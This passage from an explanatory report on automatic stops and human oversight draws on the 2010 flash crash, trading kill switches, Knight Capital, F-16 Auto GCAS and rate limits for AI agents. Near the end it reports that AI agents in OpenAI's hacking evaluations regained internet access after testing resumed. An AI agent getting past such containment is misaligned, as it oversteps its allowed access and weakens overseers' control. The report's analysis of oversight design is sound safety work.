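| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | It fell by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange automatically paused trading in the futures |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumed and the price stabilised |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Most shares had returned to normal prices |

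*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the pause worked. It started when filling the waiting orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new price. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the last six points of the fall had taken 5 milliseconds, so no person could have stopped it.

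Five seconds is also very little time for a person to understand a crash and choose a response. The pause may have helped mainly by giving trading programs time to adjust and buy orders time to build up. The timing alone does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m. while prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on that program stopping.

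Other automatic pauses did harm. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices fell sharply, so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause protected its own firm, but so many firms withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Some traded for a penny and others for $100,000. An assessor should also ask what happens if many automatic stops trigger at once.

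### Trading limits and kill switches

US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the market falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches 13%, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) reports four 7% halts by 23 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Investors had real reasons to sell, so a halt could only give them time to think.

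Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) also requires brokers to have their own controls, designed to reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule already covered Knight in 2012, and Knight had concluded that it complied. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's (2013) first case under the rule.

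The European rules are more specific. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have:

- automatic blocks on orders with an unusual price, value or size, and on excessive numbers of messages
- a limit on how often a strategy can repeat, after which the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on
- a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all orders that have not yet led to a trade
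- alerts for staff within five seconds of a relevant event
- a way to shut down without disrupting the market.

The automatic blocks act on their own, but a kill function often needs a person to activate it. It also cannot undo completed trades, so it could not have removed the positions Knight had already built up. According to Better Regulation, trading venues must have their own kill function and limit how many orders each member can send per second. These controls can still work when a firm's own controls have failed.

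CMS's *FCA* reports that the UK regulator reviewed a sample of trading firms and found that their compliance with the rules varied significantly.

### Acting when the pilot no longer can

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, puts such crashes at 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, so in 2014 the US Air Force began to fit F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes how it works:

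1. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain.
2. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to steer away.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs steeply.
4. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it hands control back.

On one training flight, a student passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet (1,340 m). Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive when it was less than four seconds from the ground.

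The designers gave the system three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would probably not accept a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore acts very late. Air Force Magazine quotes an official who said that one of its early rescues came "at the very last possible second". A pilot who intended to pull up would usually have done so by then, which keeps false activations rare. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system.

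Acting late is safe only if the automation can still prevent the harm. Uber's test car also delayed braking for one second to avoid false stops, but by the end of the delay it could no longer avoid the pedestrian.

Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the earlier formula, this suggests a failure rate below about 0.2% in the conditions tested. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. These counts are good evidence that the system saves lives, but they do not show how many crashes it failed to prevent.

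### When a driver does not respond

An automated car can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if its driver does not take over. Under UN Regulation 157, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a halt, usually in its own lane and without braking hard. If it brakes at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h, it takes nine seconds and about 160 m to stop. This is in addition to the ten seconds the driver normally has to take over.

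The manoeuvre reduces the risk but does not remove it, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped on a motorway. The manoeuvre also needs working steering and brakes. A car that can no longer follow a bend cannot stop safely in its lane unless it has a backup system.

### When the automatic stop is at fault

Automatic stops can fail like the systems they protect. MCAS, for example, was an automatic protection that failed because of one faulty sensor. A stop should therefore not rely on the same sensor or software as the system it protects. It should also measure something simple, such as the total value of a firm's positions, so that it can work without identifying the cause of the failure.

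When stopping a system would be dangerous, the automation should move it to a tested safe state instead, as Auto GCAS does by putting the aircraft into a climb.

People may also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. This is a more serious concern when automation does most of the work than when it acts only in an emergency. F-16 pilots still fly the aircraft until Auto GCAS takes over. They might take more risks because they expect it to save them, so an organisation should record how often an automatic stop triggers and investigate any increase.

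These are reasons to design and test automatic stops carefully. They do not make a person who is too slow an adequate safeguard.

### False stops and missed failures

A more sensitive stop catches more failures but also interrupts more normal work. Suppose an AI agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year and 10 of them would go badly wrong. Each missed failure costs £100,000, and each false stop costs £500.

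| Setting | Failures caught | Normal tasks stopped | Missed failures a year | False stops a year | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | £1,000,000 |
| Low sensitivity | 60% | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | £405,000 |
| Medium sensitivity | 90% | 1% | 1 | 100 | £150,000 |
| High sensitivity | 99% | 10% | 0.1 | 999 | about £510,000 |

The medium setting is cheapest, although about 100 of its 109 stops are false. Managers who see only the false stops may want to switch it off, which would cost the company £850,000 a year.

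The best setting depends on how much missed failures and false stops cost. The high setting would be cheapest if each missed failure cost £1 million, while the low setting would be cheapest if each false stop shut down a factory and cost £20,000. Making it easier to restart also helps because it reduces the cost of a false stop. If that cost were only £50, the company could use the high setting and pay about £60,000 a year in total.

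### Slowing the system and undoing its actions

Slowing a system can give the overseer enough time, but often makes the system less useful. In the earlier example of a car that stops steering in a bend at 60 mph, a surprised driver needs about 1.7 seconds on average to respond but has only 1.1. At about 43 mph (70 km/h), the average driver would respond just in time, but many would still be too late. If the safety claim had to cover drivers who take four seconds, the car would have to slow to about 21 mph (34 km/h), which is impractical on a main road.

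For software, a rate limit reduces the harm done before anyone responds. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 100 records a second and the overseer takes 22 seconds to stop it. It deletes 2,200 records, but with a limit of one a second it would delete only 22. The limit would also slow legitimate work, so a job of 100,000 deletions would take 28 hours instead of 17 minutes. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, because 100 copies could otherwise still delete 100 records a second.

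A badly chosen rate limit can make things worse. In the flash crash, the fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other programs rapidly traded the same contracts back and forth, the volume rose and the fund's program sold faster. It finished selling in 20 minutes, whereas the fund had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts. A fixed limit on contracts per minute would have prevented this.

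People have more time to step in when an AI system's actions can be undone. A company could keep deleted records for 30 days or hold an agent's payments for an hour. The delay has to be longer than the time between checks, because a one-hour hold does little if nobody looks at the payments until the next morning. The agent also must not have permission to permanently erase the records or release the payments itself.

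Undoing actions can also cause problems. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those shortly before the crash. As many firms withdrew from the market during the crash, one risk that some weighed was that exchanges would cancel only one side of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions. Organisations should therefore decide in advance which actions they will reverse.

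### Approval, earlier warnings and not deploying

An approval step is most useful for actions that cannot be undone, such as publishing private data, if the agent rarely asks for approval of anything else. The organisation still has to test the reviewers, because most people in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

An earlier warning helps if someone has the job of acting on it. Knight's 97 e-mails came early enough, but no one acted on them. Early warnings may help more than startle training, because they give people more time to respond instead of using it up.

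If none of these measures is enough, the organisation should not deploy the system, at least not in the conditions where it fails. A carmaker might allow automated steering on straight roads but not in sharp bends. Before rejecting a system completely, the organisation should consider what people will use instead. Employees who cannot use an approved agent may turn to one that nobody monitors.

### What people still have to do

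Automatic stops leave people with decisions that can wait. People control the system before it runs by setting its limits and deciding how many false stops to accept.

After a stop, someone has to decide whether to restart. OpenAI, for example, resumed its hacking evaluations in July 2026 before it had explained its agents' behaviour, and the agents soon regained internet access. Even if OpenAI succeeds in automating shutdown for severe problems, people will still have to judge when it is safe to continue.

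*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) recommends interventions that end by themselves, so that nobody has to remember to switch the system back. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while children walk past. This works when the reason for the pause goes away. After an unexplained failure, it is safer to keep the system off until a named person restarts it, as the European trading rules require for strategies that repeat too often.

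People also have to find out what went wrong and whether the same weakness exists elsewhere. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders, and ten months later one of them did.
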